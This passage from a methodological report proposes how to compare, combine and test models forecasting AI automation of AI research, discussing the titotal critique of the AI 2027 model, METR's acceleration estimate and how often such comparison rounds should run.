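A *minority statement* lets any team explain, on the same page as the headline result, why it thinks the result is wrong. This takes very little effort, but readers will skip the statements if every team writes one, so the convener should limit each to about 100 words and print them only next to claims of agreement.

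The last of the six rules, *no default average*, will meet the most resistance. It requires the convener to show each family's results separately and combine them only for a stated purpose.

### If a policymaker needs one number

A minister who asks when AI will automate AI research may have no use for nine separate answers, and if the convener won't combine them, a journalist will. Shea and colleagues gave each group equal weight and averaged the groups' probability distributions. For a county with 200 hospital beds, this gave a 34% chance of running out of beds if workplaces reopened two weeks after the peak and an 11% chance if they stayed closed, which is far more useful to a county official than 17 separate curves.

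Averaging distributions is also safer than averaging dates. If one model gives 2030 and another gives 2050, the average date is 2040, which may be unlikely under both models. The averaged distribution keeps peaks near both original dates. In the COVID-19 trial, individual models tended to cover less than half of the uncertainty in the combined result, so combining them made the forecast more uncertain.

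The case for a combined figure is weaker in the AI exercise. It would have fewer models, most of them related, so the result would depend heavily on the weights, as it did when Epoch AI's staff weighted published forecasts. A minister whose government needs five years to set up a regulator should ask for the probability that AI will be able to do 95% of research tasks within five years. The convener could answer with a range, such as 20% in one family of models and 60% in another. If the minister insists on a single figure, the convener can average the distributions, giving each family equal weight, and publish the result alongside the range and an average that gives each model equal weight.

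Policymakers choosing between policies may not need a date. The models in the COVID-19 trial disagreed widely about the number of infections, but they mostly ranked the four rules in the same order. The same happened with models of the 2014 Ebola outbreak. AI models might also agree on which of two policies delays a milestone more. The convener would have to check that the agreement isn't built into the models. In the hand-worked round, every model with a compute input showed a delay when compute growth halved, but no other result was possible because more compute always helps in their equations.

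### Disagreement that comes only from definitions

A convener who worries about false agreement may accept a wide spread of results too readily. In the hand-worked round, much of the apparent gap between Kokotajlo's doubling time and Kwa's may have come from using "uplift" for both coding and research. Publishing that gap as scientific disagreement could have misled readers as much as a false consensus would.

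As a check, the protocol should include a few questions that the teams can answer from its text alone, like the COVID-19 trial's example of the number of days in a closure that never ends. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year for three years, for example, every team should report 17.6-fold growth. A team that reports 6.8 has probably started a year late. The convener can find the error before the teams debate what the result means for takeoff.

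Mismatched definitions can also hide a disagreement. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the AC was 2032. Two months later, Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research was also 2032, and Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification. But with typical parameters, Kwa's model reaches the level of an AC 15 to 22 months before 99% automation, so the two forecasts were more than a year apart on a common milestone.

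## How could the results be tested, and how often should the exercise be repeated?

Converting forecasts to a common milestone shows how far apart the models are, but readers will also want to know which of them to trust. Nobody can score a forecast date for automated AI research until the date arrives. Three other tests are possible sooner:

- A *backtest* gives a model only the inputs that were known at some past date and compares its output with what happened next.
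- A *short-run test* scores forecasts of measurable quantities 6 to 24 months ahead.
- A *stress test* feeds a model extreme inputs and checks whether the answer makes sense.

### What a critic found in the AI 2027 model

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the *Timelines Forecast* model, which supported the *AI 2027* scenario. The critique was in effect a stress test and a backtest, and the model did badly on both.

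One part of the model extrapolated the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. In 40 to 45% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings then take a limited time:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The starting horizon does not appear in this sum, so, as titotal pointed out, an AI starting with a one-nanosecond horizon would reach any threshold within the same 45 months.

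Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the doubling time depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. With this correction, the curve behaves sensibly when extended backwards. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. The first of those doublings takes 16 years, and all of them together take about 160. But the code didn't make this adjustment, and a user who changed only the starting horizon would not have known to make it. A protocol for stress tests should therefore state which parameters have to change together.

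The backtest was more damaging. The model included a factor for how much AI speeds up AI progress, set at about 1.1 for early 2025. When titotal ran the model backwards, the factor fell to about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI had been slowing research down. Lifland traced this to a bug. The code interpolated the whole factor between 1.1 and its value for a superhuman coder, 8.5, when it should have interpolated only the part above 1. Halfway there, the two methods give

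as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Fixing the bug delayed the median date by nine months. Other corrections, prompted mostly by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, brought the total delay to more than two years. With Lifland's parameters, the median for this part of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they would have noticed the bug if they had run the backtest before publishing.

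They paid titotal $500 and conceded several points, including that a widely shared graph had not come from the model and that a curve they had fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, had not fed directly into the simulations. Titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left out one parameter, and accepted that a curve that ends in infinity might serve as a short-range approximation.

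titotal still disagrees with Lifland and Kokotajlo about what the model is good for. titotal thinks nobody should base life decisions on equations with so little evidence behind them. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that the alternative is intuition alone. They also say they should have given the accelerating curve more weight. The tests exposed errors in the code but did little to settle the shape of the curve.

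### What a backtest could use

Thomas Kwa doubts that his own model can be backtested, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. But in the discussion that followed METR's note on the model, he argued that past uplift still limits the parameters. Suppose AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. Those shares correspond to uplifts of 1.25 and 1.6, so uplift minus 1 doubled every 9.5 months or faster. With a doubling time of 9.5 months, AI would reach 95% automation in December 2029. Kwa used the AI Futures Model's time horizons and concluded more cautiously that the date should come before about 2045.

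Lifland objected that there is too little evidence about uplift to support this. The figure of 1.6 came from his group's website, which should have said 1.8. Using 1.8 in the same calculation moves the date by 15 months, to September 2028.

Measured values are even harder to use. METR's trial in early 2025 found that developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, which is an uplift of 0.84. Kwa's formula cannot give an uplift below 1, whatever share of tasks is automated. METR (2026) describes the data from its follow-up study as only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown. The follow-up cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Surveys of company staff are no substitute. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that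 the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

A better backtest would use old models, such as Tom Davidson's full takeoff model. A convener could run the 2023 code with the compute and spending people expected in 2023, then again with the actual figures. The difference between the runs would show how much of the error came from the inputs, and any error left in the second run would come from the equations and their parameters. Climate modellers did the equivalent when they simulated 1979–88.

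The code does need to predate the outcomes it is tested against, because people who build a model in 2026 know what happened in 2024 and will have chosen parameters that roughly reproduce it.

### How fast is reality compared with AI 2027?

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for Lifland and Kokotajlo to score their own predictions later. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality is on schedule and 50% means that it is moving half as fast. It put the overall pace at 58–66%. By August 2026 their group had raised this estimate to 70–90%.

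The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. The 58 to 66% range comes from averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these two figures a worse guide.

The individual results vary a great deal:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
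| OpenAI's annual revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Highest valuation of an AI company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the model's own curve | – | pace of 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the curve in the published graph | – | pace of 0.66 |

The last two rows compare the same measurements with different curves. A coding error made the curve in the published graph rise too fast, so actual progress looks slow by comparison. In the scenario, full coding automation comes around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. Reaching it would take 20 months at a pace of 1.04 and 32 months at 0.66. Someone using only this metric could therefore get dates a year apart, depending on which curve they took as the forecast.

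The AI Futures Project notes that the grade for uplift is arguably too harsh. Progress looks slow mainly because the forecasters have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, when the scenario begins.

The list of predictions also changed between gradings. In August the group dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the apparent improvement since February may come from the new list. An exercise could avoid this by fixing the quantities, the reference curves and the averaging rule when the teams submit their forecasts.

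The exercise should also include forecasts from people and simple trend lines, because there is little reason to trust a complicated model that can't beat them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviews a survey that could be a starting point. Its respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

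### Could METR's acceleration estimate serve as a test?

The timeline models are mainly about how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR's November report on Anthropic is the most direct attempt to measure that. It relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the index grew by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

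Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists other ways of analysing the data. The last column of the table applies METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the past | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| Lowest alternative | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| Highest alternative | 2.9× | 2.5× |
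| Models from all developers included | 1.4× | 1.3× |

Whether a forecast looks accurate depends on the analysis used to score it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That forecast is much too low compared with the main estimate, but about right if the calculation includes every developer's models. Adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models also raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The protocol would have to specify the analysis and which models it includes before anyone submits a forecast.

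The convener can score the total acceleration as long as Anthropic or an evaluator keeps publishing the index. AI's share of it is harder to score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the 80% or check whether a model got the right pace for the right reason. Teams should forecast both, but the convener should score only the total for now.

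The total can still test whether a model is consistent with other evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before.
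2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the required labour uplift is the square of that speed-up, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps a tenfold uplift by now.

Under Greenblatt's rule from Kwa's July note, progress rises with labour uplift to the power 0.55, so an uplift of only 3.5 would double the pace. Two models could therefore match METR's figure exactly but differ threefold in their estimates of uplift. A good study of uplift inside an AI company could distinguish between them, which is another reason to ask teams for several outputs from the same run.

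### Why good scores may not identify the right model

titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's time horizons up to early 2025, each with three adjustable parameters. They fit almost equally well. One gives an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

In a similar case from the hand-worked round, two versions of Kwa's formula differ only in whether the automation curve levels off at 100% or 105%. Both start from an uplift of 2 and grow at the same underlying rate.

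| Months from the start | Uplift with a ceiling of 100% | Uplift with a ceiling of 105% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 36 | 16 | 47 |

After a year the two versions differ by about 5%, while current estimates of uplift differ several-fold. No realistic test could distinguish the versions at that point, even though their dates for 99% automation are almost two years apart. After three years the difference is obvious, but by then AI does almost 98% of research in one version, so learning which version is right would have little value as a warning.

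Short-run tests are better at finding wrong models. Under the AI Futures Model, the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. If a rival model had put the chance at 20%, the usual rule for comparing forecasts would multiply the odds in the rival's favour by at least five. That is a substantial shift for a single observation, though it depends on METR's guess about AI's share.

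A model may also score well on several quantities because of one correct assumption. If time horizons, ECI and revenue all rise faster than expected in the same year, a model that assumed fast progress will do well on all three. The convener should group quantities that tend to move together and count each group once, much as it would count each family of models once.

Scores from years of steady growth cannot settle some disagreements, such as the one between Whitfill and colleagues' model and Kwa's about slower compute growth. These will need experiments inside companies.

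Stress tests can help assess long-run projections, provided people agree on what a sensible answer is. In Kwa's model, for example, unlimited compute gives unlimited progress, which Lifland finds implausible. Kwa is less troubled, because he thinks developers with infinite compute could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold during the period he models. It would be more useful to test extreme but possible inputs, such as compute growth stopping, or a hundredfold increase in compute with no new staff. Teams should say in advance what they think a reasonable model would do.

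### How often to repeat it

CMIP has started a new phase about every five years, which suits a field whose underlying physics doesn't change. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts about every quarter. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved by about two years. AIMIP, which was quick by climate standards, took ten months from protocol to published comparison. An AI exercise that took as long would publish forecasts that several teams had already abandoned.

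The measurements change quickly too. According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk by METR's Joel Becker, he observed that benchmarks now go from informative to saturated quickly. METR revised its time-horizon tasks twice in 2026, so a forecast should name the version it refers to. When a new version comes out, somebody should run a few AIs on both the old and new versions so that old forecasts can still be scored.

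Two kinds of round would suit these conditions:

| | Short round | Full round |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | every six months | every two years, or sooner if several teams change their equations |
| Runs | native, shared history, and compute growth halved | all four tiers, plus backtests and stress tests |
| Forecasts for scoring | 6, 12, 18 and 24 months ahead | the same |
| Discussion between teams | none | between two sets of submissions |
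| Work for each team | a few days once the code runs | about six weeks |

With rounds six months apart, every short-run forecast can be scored at a later round. Scores for six-month forecasts will often be uninformative, because over six months the difference between AECI's old and new growth rates amounts to about seven points, the width of Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro. Forecasts for a year or more ahead should count for more.

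The runs in the short round should stay the same from one round to the next. If a team has changed its model, it should also run the old version on the new data, because an unchanged forecast can hide two changes that cancel out. For example, a team's median could stay at 2031 because new data moved it to 2029 and new equations moved it back.

The exercise needs an archive of submissions. Each submission should include the code, the parameter distributions, the random seed, the data version and a list of changes since the last round. This would help prevent the confusion that arose in the dispute between Lifland and titotal. Lifland put a revised model online before announcing it, when titotal had already written most of the critique of the previous version. Readers then had to work out which criticisms applied to which model.

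The short rounds should start first. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so if a full round began early that year, its results could still be coming in when the milestone is reached.
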